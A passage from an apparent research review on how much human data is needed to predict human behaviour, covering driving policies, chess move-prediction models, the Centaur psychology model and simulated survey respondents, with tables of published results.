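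Much of what the policy learned from people was to drive more slowly. It took an average of 3.8 seconds to finish a scene without human data and 6.4 seconds with it. Its average distance from the recorded driver's position fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel, and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, and the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. In Yang and colleagues' cooking game, too, the self-play program differed from people mainly in its pace. A typical pace takes little data to estimate, which may be why the curve flattens so early. A simple penalty on speed might have achieved some of the same improvement without any recordings.

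### Predicting drivers takes more data

A car can fit in with human traffic without driving like a person. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how closely their model's driving resembled people's with a realism score from a public Waymo competition, which compares simulated and recorded driving on features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles. Their model scored 0.680 without human data and 0.725 with 30 minutes of it, and more data did not improve the score. SMART drove more like people, scoring 0.755 with the full dataset, but caused more collisions.

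The realism score stayed the same as the anchor became a better predictor, even though Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the anchor's quality limits the score.

| Human driving used | Anchor's cross-entropy on new scenes | Actions predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15.68 | 23% |
| 30 minutes | 5.27 | 36% |
| 3 hours | 1.64 | 48% |
| 30 hours | 1.27 | 53% |

The limit may therefore come from something else, perhaps the reward, which favours arriving early however much human data the anchor has. The anchor's learning curve matters more to a developer who wants a human model, because the anchor is the network that learned to predict people, and it was still improving at 30 hours.

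Waymo's own researchers studied prediction with far more data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of manual driving, or 5.6 million miles. Their models receive the last five seconds of a traffic scene and predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, who may be drivers, cyclists or pedestrians. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and found that the lowest achievable cross-entropy fell smoothly as they spent more computation on training. The curve that fitted best was

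L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

where C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and L∞ is an error that remains however much computation they add. This remainder could be the noise ceiling of driving. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it also reflects the limited size of the dataset, overlap between training examples, and the simplified description of each scene that the models receive.

The study also measured how best to divide computation between a larger model and more data. With ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computation, the best driving model is about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so it trains on much more data. One proposed reason is that most driving is uneventful, so a model has to process many hours of driving straight ahead to encounter enough unusual manoeuvres.

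This dataset is almost 900,000 times larger than 30 minutes of driving, but the two studies' models have different tasks. A self-driving car is given its destination and needs only one acceptable way through a scene, whereas a forecasting model has to assign the right probability to each thing other drivers might do without being given their destinations. The scaling study varied data and model size together to make the best use of computation, so it doesn't show how well the best possible model would predict from 30 minutes or 30 hours of driving data.

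Forecasting data can be easier to collect than these totals suggest, because a car with sensors records everyone around it. Baniodeh and colleagues removed the sensor car's own movements from the training data and tested how well the models predicted them. Ten miles of observing other road users improved the predictions as much as two to three miles of recordings of the car's own driver. The observations all came from Waymo's cars, though, and footage from other sources might be less useful.

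### What the 30 minutes leave out

The "30 minutes" counts only the driving that Cornelisse and colleagues used to train the anchor. Self-play used 50,000 scenes from the same dataset, which total 125 hours of logs at nine seconds each. Each scene supplied a road map and everyone's starting position and destination, with their last recorded position serving as the destination. The policy never saw how people moved between these two points, but the points still contain information about people, such as how closely they follow one another and which way they turn.

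An appendix reports how performance depends on the number of scenes. The table shows at-fault collisions in the 200 difficult test scenes.

| Scenes used for self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

A policy that had practised in 1,000 scenes without any human driving data caused far fewer collisions than one that had 30 minutes of human data but only 10 or 100 scenes. With 10 scenes, the collision rate was 39.6% with three hours of human data, no better than with 30 minutes. Human data helped at every number of scenes, but it could not make up for a lack of varied roads and traffic.

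Cornelisse and colleagues also trained a driving policy among replayed human drivers instead of copies of itself. It had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed drivers, fewer than any of the self-play policies, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of itself. A low collision rate with replayed drivers may therefore partly reflect practice with traffic that never reacts. None of the tests involved real drivers who could respond to the car.

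### Driving in a new city

A developer who wants to operate in another country may have no local logs for choosing starting positions and destinations. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* by moving a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. They cloned the policy from eight hours of Boston recordings, divided into 3,200 nine-second scenes. They then gave it a map of Singapore, speed limits and rough traffic densities, and wrote a simple program that places cars on the map and assigns them destinations. The policy practised on this map by self-play for a billion time steps. As in the Waymo experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy close to the cloned model, but here it also started from the cloned model's weights.

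| Policy | Reached its destination in Singapore | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Cloned in Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Cloned in Boston, then self-play on Singapore's map | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded Singapore drivers, with their actions rounded | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The range in the third row covers versions of the policy saved at different points in training, some with higher success and others with higher realism. The last row shows real driving replayed in the simulator's coarse steps, and its realism score is roughly the highest a policy could reach.

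The comparison with the policy cloned in Singapore makes the method look better than it is, because that policy had no self-play to correct its compounding errors. A fairer baseline was cloned from the same amount of Singapore driving, eight hours, and then trained by self-play there. It did only slightly better than the policy with no local recordings, so the recordings added little once a policy could train on the local map.

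Wang and colleagues also removed other parts of the method. A policy that practised in Boston instead of Singapore did much worse when they moved it to Singapore, so practice on the local roads was essential. A policy that practised in Singapore with no human data almost always reached its destination, but its speed and acceleration were less human. The policy therefore learned how people handle a car from the Boston recordings and where to drive from the Singapore map. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, which the policy cloned from the Boston recordings failed to do in 36% of attempts, compared with 0.9% after self-play. Transfers from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh gave similar improvements.

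In this case, a map and the assumption that drivers want to arrive without crashing replaced most of the local data. This worked because the two cities differ mainly in their roads and in which side people drive on, and a map contains both. Wang and colleagues point out that a map doesn't contain local habits and courtesies. These may partly explain the remaining gap to real Singapore drivers, though the realism score captures them only as far as they affect how cars move.

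Self-driving cars may soon need no human examples of how to drive. *DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, describes a system that learned by trial and error in scenes built from driving logs, without imitating the drivers in them. It scored 95.3 on a driving benchmark on which human drivers score 94.8. But the benchmark measures how well the car drives, and a car that outscores people may still predict them poorly, as the cooks trained without human data did. The system also relied on models of other people's behaviour during training. Pedestrians repeated their recorded movements, and most other cars followed a hand-written rule.

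### Chess players of a given strength

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but the strongest move is often not the one a person would play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that learned by behaviour cloning to predict human moves. Each network covers a different rating level, from 1100 to 1900, on a scale that runs from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. A successor, Maia-2, covers all the levels with one network and trained on 169 million online games containing 9.1 billion positions, an average of about 15 million games for each of its 11 rating levels.

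*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of these models on the same 884,049 positions. The test left out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and moves that players made with little time left.

| Model | Human moves predicted | Parameters | Sees earlier positions or moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 million | No |
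| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | Yes |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes |
| Maia-3, small version | 55.4% | 5 million | Yes |
| Maia-3, full version | 57.1% | 79 million | Yes |

Even the smallest Maia-3 beat Maia-2 by more than three points, so model size doesn't explain the improvement. Some of it came from the network's design, and some came from showing the model earlier positions in the game. Under the rules of chess, how a position arose has almost no bearing on the best move, but it helps predict what a person will play, because people follow plans that show in their recent moves. Monroe and colleagues found that showing the model the previous seven positions raised its accuracy substantially, but showing it 31 gave no further significant gain.

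*Otter* (2026) predicted 47.6% of moves with a basic model that sees only the current position, and 55.2% with the full model, which also uses the game's history and information about time. Maia-2 had reported 53.3% with about 45% more training data, although the two papers used different tests. A few earlier moves by the same person can therefore improve predictions more than tens of millions of games by other people.

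GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, also beat Maia-2. It had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves, and its training text probably included many published games. Its score shows that a model built for other purposes can learn a useful prior about human play, though it needed hundreds of times more parameters than the largest specialised model.

The models differ in design and inputs as well as data, so these comparisons do not form a learning curve. It is also unclear how close 57% is to the noise ceiling, because few positions after the opening recur often enough to measure how much players' moves vary.

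### One player, 20 games

Maia predicts the typical player of a given strength. To predict a particular person, earlier researchers fine-tuned it on that person's games, but they needed about 5,000 games to improve on the general model. With 1,000 games, the fine-tuned model was worse. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of players on the chess website Lichess have played that many. The paper's method, Maia4All, improves on the general model with 20 games, or about four hours of play.

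Maia-2 represents each rating level by a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, that adjusts the network's predictions. Tang and colleagues first gave each of 1,100 "prototype" players, the 100 most active at each of the 11 levels, a separate embedding and continued training the entire network on their games. This made the network, which had previously needed to distinguish only 11 kinds of player, more sensitive to differences between individuals.

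They then trained a second network to recognise which prototype had played a given set of moves. For a new player, this network finds the most similar prototypes, and a weighted average of their embeddings becomes the starting point for the player's own embedding. Fine-tuning on the player's games then adjusts only the 128 numbers in that embedding. The table compares this method with adjusting an embedding in the original Maia-2, which predicted 51.5% of these players' moves before any adjustment.

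| Games from the new player | Maia-2 with an adjusted embedding | Maia4All |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| 50 | 51.9% | 53.3% |
| 200 | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| 500 | 52.0% | 53.7% |

The first 20 games raised Maia4All's accuracy by 1.8 points over Maia-2, and the next 480 added only 0.4. Finding similar prototypes gave an accuracy of only 51.7% before the final adjustment. Restricting that adjustment to 128 numbers also helped when data were scarce. Adjusting the whole network instead lowered accuracy to 53.0% with 20 games but raised it to 54.0% with 500. As with gambles, a constraint helps most when there are few observations and begins to reduce accuracy as they accumulate.

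Tang and colleagues describe their method as 250 times more data-efficient, because 20 games now give about the same improvement as 5,000 did before. The ratio is approximate, because the earlier method started from a different model and researchers had tried only a few amounts of data. The count of 20 excludes the games of the prototype players, who supplied up to 2,500 each, or 2.75 million in total. Every new player benefits from the same prototypes, so on a website with millions of users they add little data per person. The method can't be used in a field where nobody has long records of anyone. The "new" test players were active players whose later games the researchers withheld, and people who really have played only 20 games may be less consistent.

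The same 20 games help a model identify a player much more than they help it predict the player's next move. The recognition network used them to pick the right prototype out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy, but knowing the player raised the accuracy of move prediction by less than two percentage points. A model can identify a person by combining evidence of small habits from 800 positions, but any one move depends mostly on the position and the player's strength.

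Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tried to imitate 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. They gave each player an embedding in Maia-2 but skipped the training on prototypes. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%, about the same small gain Tang and colleagues found without prototypes. Accuracy started low because of distribution shift. Maia-2 learned from online players and puts everyone rated above 2000 in one group. *Matilda* (2026) addresses very strong players by starting from Maia-3's predictions and learning how each person departs from them.

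Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy on single moves is a poor measure of style, because it penalises a model for choosing a different move that the player might well have made. They sorted moves into a grid of 225 cells, with similar moves close together, and compared how often the model and the player landed in each cell. On their measure, where 0 means identical distributions, different samples of a player's own games differed by 0.046 on average, and the fine-tuned model differed from the player by 0.141. Letting the model search ahead before each move reduced the model's difference to 0.101 but lowered its accuracy on single moves from 45.5% to 26.3%.

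The model probably did not become more like the players, since it predicted far fewer of their moves. Like some of Jiang and colleagues' simulated drivers, it may have matched how often people take each action but not when they take it. Sogliuzzo and colleagues themselves warn that search may only smooth out the distribution of moves. Cross-entropy would avoid the problem they raise with accuracy, because it gives a model credit for the probability it assigned to the player's move, even if that move was not its first choice. With 20 games, Tang and colleagues' model lowered cross-entropy from Maia-2's 1.51 to 1.46, and with 500 games it lowered it to 1.44.

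## Language models trained on pooled psychology experiments

Most psychology experiments have their own task and a few hundred participants at most, so the field has small amounts of data about thousands of activities, rather than the enormous amounts about one activity that driving logs or chess websites provide. Researchers can describe almost any experiment in words, so a language model can take it as input, which a network built for chess cannot do even for a memory test. The language model has also learned a great deal about people from its training text. Researchers therefore hope that training it on a fairly small collection of experiments will let it predict human behaviour in experiments that nobody has run yet.

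### Psych-101 and Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on Psych-101, a dataset they assembled of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The tasks include memory tests, sorting objects into categories, choices between gambles, and "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text by hand. Each transcript contains the instructions for one participant's session, then what happened on every trial.

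They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They froze all of these and trained only small additions called low-rank adapters. Each layer of the network multiplies its input X by a table of numbers W, and the adapter adds a correction to the result:

Y = XW + α × X L₁ L₂

L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows, and α sets the size of the correction. If W maps 8,000 numbers to 8,000, it has 64 million entries, while L₁ and L₂ together have 128,000. Across the whole network, the adapters have 0.15% as many parameters as the original model. Like the 128-number embeddings for chess players, they limit how far the new data can move the model from its prior. Training minimised cross-entropy only on the participants' responses and took five days on one graphics card. The model overfitted when trained for longer.

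### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants and compared Centaur with the original Llama and 14 specialised psychological models, such as prospect theory. Centaur predicted these participants' behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. They then tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives average cross-entropy, so lower values are better.

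| What was new | Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Held-back participants in Psych-101 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | A planning task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task structure | A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logic questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

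The rows can't be compared because the tasks differ in their number of possible responses. In the first row, Centaur gave people's actual responses a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason did no better than the original, so Centaur's improvement came from the behavioural data.

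Without any fine-tuning, Llama predicted the behaviour of new participants almost as well as theories that the researchers had fitted to the other 90% of participants. However, Llama could use each new participant's earlier trials.

The new experiments resemble Centaur's training data more than their labels suggest. Psych-101 contains bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, and it includes reasoning about probability and causes, though not logic. The specialised model in the third row was also a weak baseline. Its parameters came from a two-option task, and its score of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 expected from guessing evenly among three options. A psychologist could have refitted it with data from a few dozen participants in the new task, so the comparison doesn't show how many such participants Centaur replaces. Centaur also predicted behaviour significantly better than Llama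 in five of six further kinds of experiment, which included moral dilemmas and economic games.

Part of Centaur's lead comes from its input. Centaur receives everything the participant has done so far, whereas the specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody. Psychologists usually fit those parameters to each person. The participant's history let Centaur beat the standard noise ceiling in two datasets, one of them choices13k. When Binz and colleagues made it predict each choice separately, without this history, it only matched the specialised models and covered roughly half the distance to the ceiling. For gambles, training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million choices gave no advantage over a good theory until the model also had the person's earlier answers.

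### Does Centaur use the task or only the habits?

Someone who has pressed the same button ten times will probably press it again, whatever the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) tested how much Centaur relies on such patterns. In some tasks, Centaur beat the specialised models without any description of the task. In others, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the record of earlier choices.

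Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it predicts behaviour best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with a false instruction to always answer J, or deleted everything except the button presses. Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and in two when only the button presses remained. It predicted better with the original transcripts, but Liu and Ding conclude that it exploits superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

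The false order is a poor test of a model of human behaviour. If a transcript includes an order always to press J but the participant presses other keys, the best prediction is that this person will keep ignoring the order. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) similarly describes Centaur's job as continuing a story about someone else taking part in an experiment. On that view, Centaur performs one task rather than 160, but it may still perform it well. Deleting the instructions also leaves a lot of information in place. In one of the four tasks, about planting trees, every trial still includes how leafy the tree was and how many points planting it would have earned.

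Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information in smaller steps and from more experiments. They fine-tuned 14 language models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and ran eight of them on altered transcripts of 27 experiments. They measured how much of the model's predictive power survived as

R = (ln k − cross-entropy with altered text) / (ln k − cross-entropy with full text)

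where k is the number of possible responses, so that ln k is the score of an even guess. With two options, ln k is 0.69. A model that scores 0.50 with the full text and 0.53 without the instructions has an R of 0.84.

| Text the model received | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced by placeholders such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

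These models therefore depend heavily on what the participants saw and were told. A model that merely lacked information could score 0 by guessing evenly, so the negative scores mean the models made confident mistakes, probably because their training included no transcripts full of placeholders. Some of the drop comes from this unfamiliar text, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained to predict from choices alone could do. It does make a pure shortcut an unlikely explanation for most tasks. Xie and Zhu's result also holds in the two tasks with long sequences of trials that they examined, but not on average across the 27.

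### Predicting choices and producing them

A developer who wants to simulate an experiment has no human choices to put in the transcript, so the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder than predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swap after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts "the same machine as last time" will be right about most people in most rounds. But when it plays by itself, it never switches machines, even after the payoffs change.

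They tested Centaur on this slot-machine task and two others. Centaur predicted the slot-machine choices better than Llama, but when the models played alone, Llama adapted more convincingly to the swap. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed machines. The choices the models predicted came from a simulated learner, so this part of the study provides little direct evidence about people. The second task used human data and was among those Centaur had trained on. People explore more in this task when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play showed no such difference. Centaur had no training data from the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants must work out a hidden sorting rule that later changes. It predicted people's choices less well than a specialised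 model and, when playing alone, kept applying the old rule far more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the second task alone and reached a more favourable conclusion. Its average reward was 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and it showed a similar tendency to try the less familiar option. The two results are compatible, because Namazova and colleagues looked at how good the choices were at each point in the game, while Binz and colleagues compared overall figures for each run.

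Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves wildly implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to a news report, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and could be made to respond within a millisecond. Bowers and colleagues also complain that Centaur explains nothing, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching human behaviour doesn't prove human-like thinking. But a model of human behaviour can be useful without explaining it. The memory and speed results matter more for prediction, because limits on memory and speed are among the safest things to assume about people in any new environment, and Centaur had evidently not learned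 them from fine-tuning.

Researchers have continued to use Centaur as a stand-in for human participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) states that data from recent versions are often hard to tell from human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran each one on 25 simulated participants, and developed theories from the answers. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people, and report that such theories can generalise to humans. That would be hard to achieve if the simulated choices were badly wrong. But the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has its own knowledge of psychology, so some of the success may come from that knowledge rather than from Centaur's data.

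### More participants or more experiments

Oh and Gobet trained models on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of Psych-101. For their largest model, the four doublings lowered cross-entropy on new participants by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Fine-tuning on the full dataset lowered it by 0.138, from 0.647 to 0.509. A sixteenth of the data, roughly 600,000 choices by 3,400 people, was therefore enough for two thirds of the improvement.

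Each of these subsets contained all 160 experiments. The curve is nearly flat, which shows that adding participants improves predictions very little in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet then tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| | New participants, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores for eight fine-tuned models | 0.509–0.537 | 0.788–1.033 |
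| Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models, out of 14, that beat it | 14 | 3 |

Model size hardly mattered in familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters came within 0.02 of one with 14 billion, but it mattered a great deal in new ones. Most of the fine-tuned models did worse in new experiments than a language model, usually a larger one, with no behavioural training. What a larger model had learned from ordinary text helped more in an unfamiliar experiment than training on ten million human choices from other experiments. Binz and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this with Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur that did well close to its training data but was less reliable further away. Oh and Gobet suspect that adding experiments would help more than adding participants, as the theory and the lottery results would also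 suggest, but they kept the number of experiments constant and so could not test this.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) describes Psych-201, a newer and larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, including more children and more people outside Western countries. Centaur, trained on the older collection, predicted the new tasks better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. This rebuts the criticism that Centaur merely overfitted its 160 experiments, but not the criticism by Namazova and colleagues, because Centaur was again predicting people's choices from their own earlier ones.

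Neither collection follows the same person across experiments, so a model cannot learn from them how a person's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model on pairs of tasks completed by the same person. The model receives the person's transcript from one task, such as a bandit, and a description of the other, such as bargaining over money, and generates the person's transcript for the second task. The tests cover both new people and tasks withheld from training.

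### Why chat assistants make worse human models

A language model's prior about people can be systematically wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus on simulating or predicting people's choices between gambles. The models' answers followed expected value more closely than people's actual choices do. People similarly overestimate how rational others are, and when the models inferred someone's preferences from their choices, their inferences correlated highly with those of human judges. A model can therefore interpret people's choices much as other people would and still predict those choices poorly.

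Those five models are now several generations old. The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues provides newer evidence and points to a cause. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason or process images. The study compared base and post-trained versions of three open model families on Psych-201. Post-training made nearly every model worse at predicting people, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning. These effects are small but growing. Among Qwen models, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models improved with each generation.

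After post-training, a model's first choice matched people's less often, so overconfidence alone does not explain its worse predictions. The losses were largest in reasoning and language tasks. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that training on correct answers overwrites what the base model had learned about human mistakes. This fits Liu, Geng and colleagues' result, although the newer study measured how well models predict responses in general, not whether their errors lean towards rationality. Zhu and colleagues' test of Llama 3 suggests that the knowledge may survive inside the network without showing in its answers.

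A developer building a human model should therefore start from a base model where one is available. Adding the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire scores to the transcript made little difference. It raised or lowered the quality of individual predictions by no more than 0.02 standard deviations.

### Unseen studies in social science

Most of Psych-101 consists of repeated choices, which give a model plenty of evidence about each person. Social science experiments often ask one question after showing different groups different texts, and the aim is to predict how the groups' answers will differ. Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses by 400,491 people in 210 of these experiments. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on some of the studies and tested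 it on others. Its predicted distributions of answers were 26% closer to people's than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. When the training data included some conditions of a study, predictions for that study's other conditions improved by 71%, much more than when the model was trained only on other studies.

Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on 63 published experiments and tested it on 15 others. General language models tend to exaggerate experimental effects, which are usually measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. If a message raises ratings by 0.5 points and the standard deviation of individual ratings is 1, d is 0.5. A model whose simulated respondents answer nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives a d of 5 even if it gets both averages right. Chiron's virtual respondents, described earlier,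 were designed to restore this spread. Chiron's average error in d was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general models, and it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 38 of 42 cases. However, the effect sizes come from only eight studies.

### What the model may already have read

A study left out of fine-tuning may still be in the language model's pretraining data. If that data included the published results, testing the model on the study measures memory as well as prediction, and the model's accuracy will not carry over to a setting nobody has studied.

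Binz and colleagues used a method called LogProber to check whether the experiments in Psych-101 were already in the model's training text. A model that has memorised a passage gives each next word a probability close to 1 soon after the passage begins. LogProber adds up the log-probabilities word by word and fits a curve to the total. If the curve levels off very early, the passage was probably in the training text. No experiment's curve levelled off early enough to cross the method's threshold.

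This is reassuring about the wording of the transcripts, but it is little evidence about whether Llama already knew the findings. The researchers had written the transcripts themselves, so Llama could hardly have memorised them. But it could have read the original papers and dozens of textbook summaries, and learned from them that people prefer a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Checking the transcripts would not reveal that. The same doubt applies to the held-out studies of Kolluri and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues, because those studies had been run before the models were tested on them.

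Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, avoided the problem by designing 883,320 new games. They drew 1,500 at random and registered their predictions before people played them. Their simulated players are language models given instructions based on theories of behaviour, for example that the player expects others to think one step less far ahead than it does. They used human play in a few older "seed" games to select and combine instructions, then applied those instructions unchanged to the new games.

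On average, these agents predicted people's first moves better than the same language model without the instructions, the equilibria of game theory, or a cognitive hierarchy model, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In a small separate set of new games, they also predicted better than the most relevant published human data. Plonsky and colleagues similarly found that a model built on theory can predict better than old data from a related experiment. The random sample makes the agents' results easier to generalise than most, but only to the kind of games the researchers designed. The seed games and the theories both drew on human data, though the researchers collected only a small amount for the purpose.

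*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains adaptive human learning and decision making* (2025) uses a language model to generate large numbers of realistic learning problems instead of using it to model people directly. A separate network learns to solve these problems, and the regularities they share become its prior. The network predicted human choices in 15 experiments on learning and decision-making better than several established psychological models. As with Bourgin and colleagues' BEAST prior, the training examples can be generated without collecting more human data, but here they don't include a theory of human error. The method assumes that people have adapted well to the problems they usually meet.

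### Whether this counts as little data

Psych-101 contains about 254 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, around 60,000 times as many. People wrote nearly all of that text, and much of it describes what people did and why. Counting both datasets, Centaur is one of the models trained on the most human data.

A developer needs to count only the data collected for the new setting, because Meta has already trained the underlying model on the text and the same model serves every new experiment. For Centaur's new tasks, that data was only the participant's own earlier choices. BEAST and the chess prototypes similarly rely on shared data so that they need less from each new user.

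BEAST's assumptions fit on a page, so a developer can judge whether they are plausible for a new kind of choice, but nobody can list the assumptions about people built into Llama or identify which part of its training text led to a given prediction. Some of the useful text may not be about people at all, as the results with the arithmetic model suggest. The only way to find out whether a prior like Llama's works in a new setting is to collect some human answers there, since Oh and Gobet's 18 experiments show that success on 160 others is a poor guide.

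## Surveys and interviews: how many real answers a simulated respondent replaces

Surveys are a good place to measure how many human answers a model's prior can replace, because a pollster can usually put a new question to a few people before trusting the model's prediction. The new environment is a question nobody has asked yet, or a message whose effect on opinion nobody has tested. Researchers describe a person to a language model, have it answer as that person would, and compare its answers with real ones. If the simulated respondent copies a particular individual, they call it a digital twin.

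### Two hours of interview per person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story, family, work and political views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

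When people took the same survey twice, they gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore divide a simulation's agreement with a person by that person's agreement with themselves. In the study's first version, which used GPT-4o, simulations based on interviews scored 85% on this measure. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age, race and party, scored about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). The study's current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

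| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Relative to the person's own consistency | Personality traits, correlation | Economic games, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, most common or average answer | 59.3% | 75% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
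| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The relative figures make the simulations look more accurate than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. Demographics close 5% of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, the interview closes 50%, and the interview and survey answers together close 67%. The correlation of 0.73 for personality is also less impressive than it sounds, because the demographic simulations' average error on the five-point trait scales was 0.65, the same as for giving everyone the sample average.

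A model can predict a person's answers more often than that person repeats them, so self-consistency is not quite a noise ceiling. If someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, two of their answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that duplicated interview questions. The interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave the model grounds to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, it could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

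### Shorter interviews, and other people's answers

When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, the simulations still matched 67.1% of survey answers, which kept three quarters of the full interview's gain over demographics. Reducing the transcript to bullet points gave 68.7%, so most of the useful information is in the facts rather than in how people speak. As with the chess models that learn a player's habits from 20 games, a small amount of data provides most of the gain. But a random fifth of the transcript includes subjects from the whole two hours. An interviewer with only 24 minutes would have to skip some subjects or ask fewer follow-up questions, and might learn less.

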